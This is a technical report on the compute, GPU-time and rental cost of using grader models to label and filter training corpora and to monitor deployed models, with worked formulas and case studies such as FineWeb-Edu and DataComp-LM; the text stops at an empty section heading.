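# The compute cost of using AI models to label and filter training and deployment data

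## What is it for one model to label the data of another, and how is the cost counted?

Companies that build large AI models use other AI models to read the text that goes into and comes out of them. In this report, a model that does this reading is called a grader, and the model whose data it reads is called the main model. A grader takes a piece of data, such as a web page or a record of what an AI agent did, and returns a score, a label or a verdict.

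Developers use models as graders because there is too much data for people to read. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and training corpora contain many trillions. But the computing power that graders use is not available for the main model.

### Where graders work

Much grading happens before training starts. A web crawl yields a raw pool of documents, a good part of it spam, navigation menus and machine-generated filler. A grader scores each document for quality, and the developer trains on the documents that score well enough, called the kept corpus. The grader has to process the whole raw pool, including the documents the developer discards.

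Developers also use graders to remove text they don't want the main model to learn from, such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The method is much the same as for quality scoring, but the target text is rare, and letting one detailed protocol through may matter much more than losing one decent web page.

During reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the main model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. Each rollout needs a score so that training can make the better behaviour more likely. An ordinary test suite may be enough for a programming task, but the developer needs a grader for an essay or a piece of advice.

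During deployment, graders check users' requests and the main model's replies for misuse. They also check the actions of agents, which may be running commands or sending emails. The total compute used for this grading keeps growing for as long as people use the main model. A grader that can block a reply also has to be fast, because it must finish before the user gets the reply.

Two narrower words help. A classifier is a grader that a developer has trained for one labelling task, usually much smaller than a general language model. A monitor is a grader that reads what a model does, in training or in use, and raises alerts. (Some graders, known as probes, work on the main model's internal activations instead of its text.)

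### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

A language model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. The model turns tokens into predictions mostly by multiplying their internal representations by large tables of these weights. Engineers count this work in FLOPs, and each FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

The count needs very little information. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives two approximations that engineers still use. For a model with N parameters:

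- reading or writing one token costs about 2N FLOPs;
- training on one token costs about 6N FLOPs, so training on D tokens costs about 6ND.

The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Running the model once over a text in this way is called a forward pass, which is all a grader does.

Training also has to work out how to change every weight. After the forward pass, a backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and moves back through the model layer by layer. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of an open code-generation model, explains why the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Each layer needs two sets of gradients, which measure how the error would change if a number changed slightly. One set is for the layer's weights and shows how to adjust them. The other is for the layer's inputs,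 and the previous layer needs it to compute its own gradients. Each set takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per weight per token. Running a model over a text therefore takes a third as much compute as training on it.

In these formulas, N should count only the active parameters, the weights that take part in processing a given token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) notes that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses eight of 128 experts in each layer. More than one sixteenth of its parameters are active, however, because all tokens share the attention weights, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out. (Attention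 is the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens in the text.) In a dense model, one without experts, every parameter is active.

The approximation also runs low for small models on long texts. Attention compares tokens with one another, and this work grows with the length of the text without involving any parameters. The fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* is

FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

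where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside each layer. For models of the proportions used there, the second term divided by the first comes to context length / (12 × width). Take a text of 8,000 tokens. For a large model 8,192 numbers wide, attention adds about 8%. For a small classifier 768 wide it adds about 87%, so that 2N captures little more than half of the true cost. Classifiers are the graders developers most often run over everything, so this is not an idle correction. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds another term, for scoring every entry in the vocabulary as a possible next token, which also weighs most on small models. A classifier that outputs a single score avoids that one.

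For large models, the correction starts to matter only when inputs are very long. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, assumes a different layer design and counts every token's attention to every other token. Under those assumptions, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined once the context reaches eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. Few web pages approach that length, but agent transcripts can.

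### Why a score is cheaper than an explanation

A model takes less time per FLOP to read text than to write it. When reading, which engineers call prefill, it already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. When writing, which engineers call decode, it must produce one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

The difference matters because a GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, must fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply by them. In prefill, one fetch serves every token of the document, but in decode the chip must fetch the weights again for each new token, and a single request gives it very little arithmetic to do between fetches. *The qs Inequality* (2026) models the time per written token as the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory-traffic time, plus the time for any communication between chips that the system cannot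 overlap with them. In decode, the memory traffic often takes longer, leaving the arithmetic units idle. Operators partly avoid this by batching, which means writing replies to many requests at once so that they share each fetch.

During decode, the model reuses intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of the attention mechanism) that it stored in the KV cache for each earlier token. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The cache takes up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that it needs 8 gigabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens in a medium-sized model, though many designs cut this by sharing keys and values. A grader can also use the cache to answer several questions about one document while reading it only once.

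A grader that returns one score does all its computation in prefill. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts only 2 FLOPs per unit of width for the score itself, once per text. For a grader with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, that is 8,192 FLOPs for the score, compared with 16 billion for each token read. The grader also doesn't need to keep its KV cache afterwards, as *MOCAP* (2026) notes of "prefill-only" work in general. *PrefillOnly* (2025) describes serving software built for single-token outputs and names data labelling as a typical use. By discarding or offloading caches and scheduling requests better, the software handled up to four times as many requests per second without added delay.

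A grader that writes out its reasoning first uses the same compute to read the document, plus more to decode the reasoning. If it writes 500 tokens about a 1,000-token document, the FLOPs rise by half, and the time on the chip can rise by much more. Developers sometimes accept this because reasoning can make the verdict more accurate and gives people something to check.

### From FLOPs to dollars

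To turn FLOPs into a bill, one needs to know how fast the hardware really works and what an hour of it costs. EleutherAI's *transformer math* puts the relation simply: total compute equals throughput multiplied by time. The throughput has to be the rate the chips achieve in practice, which is well below the rate on the data sheet. The ratio of the two is the utilisation. So:

GPU-hours = FLOPs / (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × 3,600)

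dollars = GPU-hours × hourly price

Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOPs per second, according to *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An index that gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, stood at $2.82 in January 2026.

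Suppose a grader with 8 billion active parameters reads and scores a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Processing these billion tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 11.2 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The job costs about $31 at $2.74 an hour and about $40 at the advertised rate. At 20% utilisation, it would cost $62 at $2.74 an hour. The utilisation assumption affects the estimate more than the choice of price index does, and it is often the figure outsiders know least about.

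### Why the three units can disagree

FLOPs, GPU-hours and API price (what a provider charges for access over the internet) are all measures of a grader's cost, but they can rank the same two graders differently.

FLOP counts leave out memory traffic and communication between chips, and this omission matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Their arithmetic scales with the active parameters, but the chip must hold all the experts in memory and fetch every expert used by any token in the batch. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that when a router picks eight of 256 experts per token, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of them. Each fetched expert then processes only a few tokens, whereas a dense model uses the weights it fetches for every token in the batch.

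The effect on cost can be large. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by a company that tracks GPU rents, estimates the cost of writing a million tokens on fully used rented chips. On an H100, the estimate is $0.26 for Llama-2-70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and $0.27 for gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model with 5.1 billion active parameters. By FLOPs, the sparse model should be about fourteen times cheaper. On the older A100, it is cheaper, at $0.12 against $0.28. The exact ratios are unreliable because Ornn's figures combine measurements from different serving setups and the dense A100 figure is an estimate. The figures also cover only writing, and the costs of graders that only read should follow the order suggested by FLOPs more closely.

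API prices also reflect the provider's pricing decisions. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies input tokens by an input price and output tokens by an output price. Reasoning counts as output even if the customer never reads it, so the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a verdict. In a list of prices for 24 September 2026, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives Grok-4.20 the same price of $2.50 per million output tokens with and without reasoning, although the reasoning mode will normally write many more of them. Models also divide text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for sending each task to a suitable model, found that one model's tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens for the same queries, and therefore used observed costs rather than list prices alone. According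 to research cited in *The Price of Thinking* (2026), actual costs reversed the order of the list prices in roughly a third of 336 comparisons.

A hypothetical example shows how all three units can conflict. Grader A is the dense model from the example above. Grader B is a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters that writes 300 tokens of reasoning per document. The example assumes 40% utilisation for reading and 5% for B's writing. The 5% is not unduly low, since Ornn's H100 figure for gpt-oss-120b implies about 3% at $2.74 an hour. The example also assumes that both providers charge $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens.

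| Cost of grading a million documents | Grader A (score only) | Grader B (writes reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.78 × 10^19 |
| H100 hours | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| API charge | $100 | $220 |

B needs half as many FLOPs as A, but over a quarter more GPU time and more than twice as much money. A developer with its own chips would care most about GPU-hours, while a customer who rents access would care most about the price. FLOPs are still the best unit for comparing a grader with the training of a main model, because they do not depend on rental rates or price lists, but they understate the GPU time and money needed for graders that write a lot.

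### Coverage, overhead and mistakes

Coverage is the share of documents, conversations or actions that a given grader reads. Each grader in a system has its own coverage. If a small classifier reads everything and a large model reads only what the classifier flags as suspicious, the classifier's coverage is 100% and the large model's is perhaps 1%.

Overhead is the grader's compute as a share of the compute of the work it checks. If grader and main model process the same tokens once each, the 2s cancel and

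overhead ≈ coverage × (grader's active parameters / main model's active parameters)

If a grader with 2 billion active parameters reads everything that a 100-billion-parameter main model reads and writes, the overhead is 2%. If it reads a random tenth, the overhead is 0.2%. An overhead figure can be interpreted only if the reader knows what it is a share of, since the same amount of grading compute is a much smaller share of the compute used to train a model than of the compute used to run it for a week.

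A grader that looks for harmful items makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items missed. Most graders output a number, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

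When harmful items are rare, even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct, and a person or another system has to review the false ones too. When filtering training data, nobody needs to review the flagged documents, but the developer loses the good text among them. If the monitor read only a random tenth of the conversations, it would catch about nine of the 100 harmful ones, although its measured false negative rate would still be 10%.

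## How does labelling a training corpus compare in cost with training on it?

When a grader and a main model each read the same tokens once, the overhead is the grader's size divided by the main model's. Training takes three times as much compute per parameter and token as reading does, which lowers the overhead of labelling a training corpus. But the grader also has to read the documents that the developer then discards, which raises it.

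### The ratio and a worked example

Let n be the grader's active parameters and R the number of tokens in the raw pool. Scoring the pool costs 2nR FLOPs. Let N be the main model's active parameters and T the number of tokens it trains on. Training costs 6NT. Dividing one by the other gives

labelling compute / training compute = 2nR / 6NT = (n / 3N) × (R / T)

The first factor compares the two models, and the second compares the two amounts of text. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same accounting for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. According to the paper, reading the pool adds a lot of compute when the pool is much larger than the selected set, and matters less as the two approach the same size. For precise work, n and N should exclude the embedding table, as they do in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*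 (2025), because looking up a token's row in that table takes almost no arithmetic.

Suppose a developer trains a main model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. On H100s at 40% utilisation, this is 8.4 million GPU-hours, or about $23 million at $2.74 an hour. The table gives the cost of three labelling jobs for this model, assuming the graders reach the same utilisation.

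| Grader | Text it reads | FLOPs | Share of training | GPU rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | kept corpus, 20 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^22 | 0.33% | $77,000 |
| 1 billion parameters | raw pool, 200 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^23 | 3.3% | $770,000 |
| 70 billion parameters | raw pool, 200 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10^25 | 233% | $54 million |

A main model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^21 FLOPs to train. An 8-billion-parameter grader that reads only the kept corpus uses 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 267% of the training compute. The same grader would add 2.7% if it read the larger model's kept corpus. It does the same work per token in both cases, but training the larger model takes 100 times as much compute per token. Whether a grader's compute is negligible or prohibitive therefore depends on the size of the main model as well as the size of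 the grader.

In small research experiments, labelling often takes a lot of compute relative to training. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tests a method that records which neurons in an existing model respond most strongly to a document, then ranks documents by their similarity to examples of a target task. The experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read a pool of 150 billion tokens, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter main model on the top-ranked 30 billion. By the formula, the reading took 236% of the training compute. The percentage is high because the main model is small; with the same reader and the same pool and training set, the reading would take 2.8% of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

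### What the grader reads and writes for each document

The formula applies to a grader that reads each document once and returns a score. If the grader also writes w tokens about a document of L tokens, the FLOPs rise by a factor of 1 + w/L. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes an open corpus of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, an average of about 1,000 tokens per document. In its long output format, a grader wrote 791 tokens per document. At that length, running the 1-billion-parameter grader on the raw pool would take 6.0% of the training compute instead of 3.3%. With the condensed format of 51 tokens, it would take 3.5%.

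Shortening a grader's output can save much more GPU time than the reduction in FLOPs suggests. When Essential-Web cut the output of a 0.5-billion-parameter grader from 791 tokens to 51, each GPU processed ten times as many documents per second, although the formula gives a saving of only about 41% in FLOPs. A classification head, an output layer that gives scores without writing text, was a further 2.7 times faster than the final written format. By contrast, replacing a 32-billion-parameter grader with the 0.5-billion one while keeping the long output made the job only 3.6 times faster. A developer who wants to save GPU time should probably shorten the output before shrinking the grader.

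Batching has limited benefit for labelling. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates that a server using Google's TPU v5e chip must generate about 240 replies at once to keep its arithmetic units busy in the main matrix multiplications. With billions of documents waiting, a labelling job can fill batches of that size. But each reply has its own KV cache, and fetching those caches remains a bottleneck at any batch size.

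A grader has to process its instructions as well as the document. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to describe documents by 18 properties, from educational value to the presence of personal data. The large models that produced the training labels were given full instructions of about 14,000 tokens. A grader that processed these instructions again for every 1,000-token document would process about fifteen times as many tokens as the formula assumes. Keeping the instructions in the KV cache avoids most of that extra computation. Training can also make long instructions unnecessary. The propella-1 graders need only about 800 tokens of instructions, and the Essential-Web grader needs none. Removing the prompt made the Essential-Web grader 1.4 times faster, even though caching was already on.

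Asking several questions multiplies the compute only if each question needs its own pass. Eighteen separate passes over the raw pool with the 1-billion grader would take 60% of the training compute. The propella-1 graders answer all 18 questions in one pass, writing about 140 tokens per document, and at that length the total would be about 3.8% of the training compute. If the developer stores an embedding (a numerical summary) of each document, later questions can take even less compute. *DAiSy* (2026), a method that selects data while the main model trains, scores each candidate with a dot product of 769 numbers. This arithmetic is negligible, but the developer has to compute the embeddings first, and loading them takes time.

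Truncating documents before grading them reduces the compute needed, often by more than the average document length suggests, because a few long documents can hold much of the text. For example, with nine documents of 500 tokens and one of 5,500, a grader that stops after 500 tokens processes every short document in full but only half of the total text, which lowers the 3.3% to 1.7%. Truncation also avoids the extra attention compute that long texts require. However, the grader misses the last 5,000 tokens of the long document. That may be acceptable for a general quality score, but the dangerous part of a document could be anywhere in it.

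Some graders do more than a forward pass. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) compares four ways of scoring fine-tuning data. Word-matching takes almost no FLOPs, and small embedding models take few. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, takes one forward pass. Gradient methods estimate how training on a document would change the model, which also requires a backward pass. They therefore take 6nR FLOPs, and the ratio becomes (n / N) × (R / T). If the grader is as large as the main model, scoring a pool this way takes as much compute as training on all of it once.

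### Epochs, experts and hardware

Developers may train on the kept corpus several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. T counts every repetition, but the grader needs to read each document only once. If the 20 trillion training tokens are four epochs over 5 trillion distinct ones, and the developer still keeps a tenth of the pool, the pool shrinks to 50 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter grader then uses 0.83% as much compute as training, instead of 3.3%. This saving is limited because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work in which the returns from repetition diminished after about four epochs.

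Mixture-of-experts models can raise or lower the ratio. If the 100-billion-parameter main model used only 10 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall tenfold and the ratio for the 1-billion-parameter grader would rise from 3.3% to 33%. A sparse grader with 70 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active would use 17% of the compute needed to train the original dense main model, instead of 233%. The sparse grader needs large batches to turn that reduction into a saving in GPU time. If a router picks eight of 256 experts, a batch needs about 7,700 tokens for each expert to receive 240 on average, which a bulk labelling job can easily supply.

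Differences in utilisation often matter more. The ratio in GPU-hours is

FLOP ratio × (utilisation in training / utilisation of the grader)

and small graders tend to use the hardware badly. On one H100, Idahl and colleagues measured 12.4 GPU-hours per million documents for their 4-billion grader and 7.0 for their 0.6-billion grader. The smaller one needs 6.7 times fewer FLOPs but saves only a factor of 1.8 in time. Their throughput figures imply a utilisation of roughly 36% for the larger grader and 10% for the smaller, or less if the server skipped cached instructions. A likely reason is that some of the work, such as scheduling requests, does not shrink with the model. For training, the compute and GPU-hours that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, list for a 6.9-billion model imply about 43%.

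In the worked example, these figures mean that small graders save less in GPU-hours than in FLOPs. A 0.6-billion-parameter grader run on the raw pool needs 2.0% of the training FLOPs but about 9% of the GPU-hours. A 4-billion-parameter grader needs 13% of the FLOPs and about 16% of the GPU-hours. Lower numerical precision reduces the time a little. Using 8-bit numbers cut the propella-1 4-billion-parameter grader's time from 12.4 to 10.3 hours per million documents, with a negligible change in its labels.

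### Shrinking the pool before the grader runs

A raw pool ten times the size of the training set is a modest assumption. In DataComp-LM, a data-selection benchmark built on 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, participants choose data from a fixed pool to train a model of fixed size. At every scale of the benchmark, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the main model trains on. A 1-billion-parameter grader that read the whole pool would use 2.8 times the training compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter main model, 14 times that of the 1.4-billion model, and 47 times that of the 412-million model.

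Developers avoid this by running cheap rules first. The R in the formula is the text that reaches the grader, and simple programs can discard most of a web crawl before then. Mohri and colleagues measured how much of a Common Crawl sample survived several common filters, each applied to the whole sample:

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
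| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All of these and similar rules together | 13% |

(The English filter uses fastText, a very small text classifier that runs on ordinary processors.)

If the rules leave 13% of the 200-trillion-token pool, 26 trillion tokens reach the grader. The 1-billion-parameter grader then uses 0.43% as much compute as training, down from 3.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter grader uses 30%, down from 233%. The developer can be less selective, however, because training needs 20 trillion of the remaining 26 trillion tokens unless the main model trains on some of them more than once.

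The rules themselves take little compute by comparison. *FLUX* (2026) reports about 300 CPU-hours per terabyte for two widely used filtering pipelines and 47 for its own. At four bytes of text per token, the raw pool would be 800 terabytes, so filtering it would take between about 38,000 and 240,000 CPU-hours. Training takes 8.4 million hours on far more expensive chips. Scoring quality with fastText takes a similarly small amount of compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025) puts the time to score 15 trillion tokens at under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

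The developer loses accuracy, because rules based on word counts and repetition don't depend on what a document means. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding that standard rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens. A better grader later in the pipeline cannot recover those tokens.

### What happens as main models grow

If the grader's size and R/T stay fixed, the ratio of labelling compute to training compute is inversely proportional to the main model's size. Labelling a pool ten times the size of the training set with a 1-billion-parameter grader uses 33% as much compute as training a 10-billion-parameter main model, 3.3% for a 100-billion-parameter model and 0.33% for a 1-trillion-parameter model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of a training corpus, likewise suggests that filtering may take a smaller share of compute for larger models.

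In practice the share could fall faster, because larger models usually train on more tokens while the supply of web text grows slowly. If the developer doubles both N and T but draws on the same 200 trillion tokens, training compute quadruples and labelling compute stays the same. The 1-billion-parameter grader's share then drops from 3.3% to 0.83% of training compute.

The best share of data to keep also seems to grow with training compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of one web corpus rose with training compute C as C^0.14, from about 3% in small runs to a predicted 10% at 10^23 FLOPs. On another corpus it rose faster, to a predicted 30% at the same compute. Extending the slower trend to the worked example's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs gives about 20%, or a pool five times the size of the training set, although this is far more compute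 than the runs used to fit the trend. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire 240-trillion-token pool may beat filtering it at around 10^30 FLOPs, about 80,000 times the compute in the example. A developer with that much compute might not need a quality grader, but could still want a grader for dangerous text.

None of this helps much if the grader has to grow with the main model. If its size is always a fixed fraction k of N, the ratio becomes (k / 3) × (R / T), which does not depend on N. When R is ten times T, a grader one hundredth the size of the main model uses 3.3% as much compute as training, whether the main model has 10 billion parameters or 10 trillion, and a grader of equal size uses 333%. Recognising spam should not require a larger grader each year, but judging whether a technical argument is sound, or whether a passage would teach a stronger main model anything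 new, might well.

Yin and Rush found that data selection for fine-tuning was worth the compute only when the model being trained was about five times larger than a perplexity grader, or ten times larger than a gradient-based one. Whether selection is worth the compute depends on the quality of the labels as well as on the FLOPs.

### The largest grader a budget allows

A developer can also start from a budget. If b is the share of training compute available for labelling, rearranging the formula gives the largest affordable grader:

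n = 3 × b × N × (T / R)

| Main model | Text the grader reads | 1% budget | 5% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | kept corpus, 20 trillion | 3 billion | 15 billion | 60 billion |
| same | after cheap rules, 26 trillion | 2.3 billion | 11.5 billion | 46 billion |
| same | raw pool, 200 trillion | 300 million | 1.5 billion | 6 billion |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens (DataComp-LM) | raw pool, 7.85 trillion | 3.6 million | 18 million | 73 million |
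| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | kept corpus, 1 trillion | 30 million | 150 million | 600 million |
| same | raw pool, 10 trillion | 3 million | 15 million | 60 million |

If the developer first filters the pool with rules that need little compute, 1% of the 100-billion-parameter main model's training compute is enough to run a larger grader than 5% would be on the raw pool. For the smallest main model, even 20% of training compute is not enough to run a 1-billion-parameter grader on just the text that the developer has already decided to keep.

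These sizes are upper limits for a grader that reads each document once, writes nothing and uses the hardware as efficiently as training does. A grader that writes as many tokens as it reads can have only half as many parameters for the same FLOPs. If the budget is in GPU-hours, the limit also depends on utilisation. At 10% utilisation, a 600-million-parameter grader takes as much GPU time as a 2.7-billion-parameter grader at the 43% typical of training. On the raw pool it would therefore exceed a 5% budget, even though counting FLOPs alone would allow a model more than twice its size.

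## How do developers label trillions of tokens, and what has it cost them?

Few developers have the compute to run a 70-billion-parameter grader over a whole corpus. A classifier with a few hundred million parameters is small enough to run on all of it, but must first be trained on labelled examples. So developers combine the two in a method called label distillation. A large model labels a sample, and a small classifier is trained to predict those labels and then scores the whole corpus.

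### From a sample to a whole corpus

*Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (Kong, Gunter and Pang, 2024) describes each step. The three Apple researchers began with 878 billion tokens of web text that earlier filters had cleaned.

1. They drew two million documents and gave the middle 1,500 tokens of each to Llama-2-chat 70B, an open model from Meta. The prompt asked whether the snippet was educational and engaging for a college student, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer.
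2. They trained a classifier with 1 billion parameters on these answers. It gives each document a score between zero and one.
3. They ran the classifier on the whole corpus.
4. They kept the documents that scored above a cutoff, about a quarter of the total. The large model had approved a similar share of its sample.

The saving is easy to work out. Let M be the large model's parameters, n the classifier's, s the number of tokens in the sample and R the number in the pool. Labelling the sample costs 2Ms FLOPs, and running the classifier on the pool costs 2nR. Having the large model read everything would cost 2MR. So

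cost with distillation / cost of prompting the large model on everything ≈ s/R + n/M

Training the classifier on the sample adds a third term, which is tiny if the sample is a small part of the pool. In Apple's case, s/R is 0.34% and n/M is 1.4%, so distillation needs less than 2% of the compute required to prompt the 70-billion-parameter model on all 878 billion tokens. Prompting it on all of them would have taken nearly three times as much compute as training the paper's largest main model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. With distillation, the labelling took about 5% of that training compute.

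The formula leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the small model. Kong and colleagues pretrained their own on 400 billion tokens before training it to score documents. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took 2.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, more than the 1.8 × 10^21 needed to score the corpus. Most later projects have avoided this pretraining by starting from an open model.

### Where errors enter

The labelled sample limits what a classifier can learn. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Hugging Face, and FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Hugging Face trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 460,000 labelled pages from a single crawl in early 2024, then used it to score pages from 96 crawls. A random sample also contains very few examples of anything rare. If one page in 100,000 is of a particular kind, a sample of 460,000 pages will include about five,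 far too few to train on, so developers of safety filters have to find their examples another way.

The wording of the grading prompt also affects how well a filter works. For *FinePDFs* (2025), a corpus of text from PDF files, Hugging Face wrote four prompts, trained a classifier on the labels from each, and trained small main models on the text the classifiers selected. The original FineWeb-Edu prompt, which asks about material for schoolchildren, did best. A revised version that also rewarded expert-level text was hardly better than no filter, and stricter cutoffs made the results worse. Hugging Face suggests this is because none of its benchmarks test graduate-level knowledge. If so, a developer who relied on those benchmarks would throw away good advanced text.

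The model that labels the sample can also fail at the task. When Kong and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter labeller with the 7-billion version, the smaller model answered "Yes" for about 98% of the sample. A main model trained on the resulting selection averaged 48.1 on a set of English benchmarks, slightly below the 48.6 for a model trained on unfiltered text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the score to only 48.8, compared with 51.4 with the 70-billion labeller.

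A larger model does not always label better. *Essential-Web v1.0* measures how closely candidate labellers agree with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses a variant of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On random pages, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored 0.52, the 32-billion version 0.74 and the 72-billion version 0.70. The developers chose the 32-billion model, which was also more than twice as fast as the largest.

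The classifier then imitates the large model's labels imperfectly. Developers usually measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of documents the classifier accepts that the large model labeled acceptable) and recall (the share of documents the large model labeled acceptable that the classifier accepts). Apple's classifiers scored 0.78 with 85 million parameters, 0.81 with 302 million and 0.84 with 1 billion. FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.82. These scores measure agreement with the large model, so they leave out the large model's own mistakes.

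A classifier can score well on average and still do badly on one label. The Essential-Web classifier gives each document 12 labels, and its average kappa is 0.71, close to its teacher model's 0.74. But on the label for leftover web code and other extraction errors, its kappa is only 0.27, compared with the teacher's 0.74. Kappa exaggerates this gap because most pages have no such errors, which makes chance agreement high, but raw agreement is also lower, at 79% compared with 93%. The classifier scored higher than its teacher on reasoning depth, 0.87 to 0.67, perhaps because training on millions of labels averaged out some of the teacher's inconsistency.

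The last choice is the cutoff. Kong and colleagues got better main models as they reduced the share of data kept from 50% to 25%, but worse ones at 20%. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face chose a score of at least 3 out of 5 as a compromise, because stricter filtering improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning but worsened them on others such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. That cutoff reduced the share of pages about business, law, entertainment and travel, although the prompt contained no instruction to remove them.

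Choosing a cutoff can take more compute than grading the data, because developers usually train a main model on the data selected by each candidate cutoff. Kong and colleagues compared six shares of the data by training 1-billion-parameter models. One run at their standard length of 300 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, about as much as scoring the entire corpus. Published figures for labelling compute rarely include these experiments.

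### The corpora of 2024

FineWeb-Edu made the method widely known, although *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used it for corpora they did not release. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored the 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages. Hugging Face then trained a linear layer to turn the embeddings from an existing model of about 110 million parameters into scores, leaving that model's weights unchanged. It used 410,000 of the labels for training and 50,000 for validation.

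Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours, or about $16,000 at $2.74 an hour, and 1.3 trillion tokens passed the filter. If the sampled pages averaged 1,000 tokens, the large model needed about 45 H100-hours to read them at 40% utilisation, plus the time to write out its scores. Reading the whole corpus with the large model at the same utilisation would have taken about 1.5 million H100-hours, or about $4 million.

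Hugging Face trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU, a test of exam-style knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

DataComp-LM, released in the same month, used a fastText classifier instead of a large labelling model. Li and colleagues labelled its roughly 400,000 training documents by source, so no one had to grade individual pages. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions and answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were ordinary web pages, used as negative examples.

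The choice of examples made a large difference. Main models with 6.9 billion parameters averaged 41.0 on the benchmark's core tasks when the classifier that filtered their data was trained on instructions and forum posts, and 35.7 when it was trained on Wikipedia articles. The lower score is below the 36.9 that Li and colleagues measured for RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered only by rules and deduplication. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

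DataComp-LM's classifier processed only a small part of the 240-trillion-token pool. Rules removed about 80% of the documents and deduplication another 6%, so 13.7% reached the classifier and 1.4% remained after it. If the documents that reached the classifier were of average length, it processed about 33 trillion tokens.

### What newer corpora do differently

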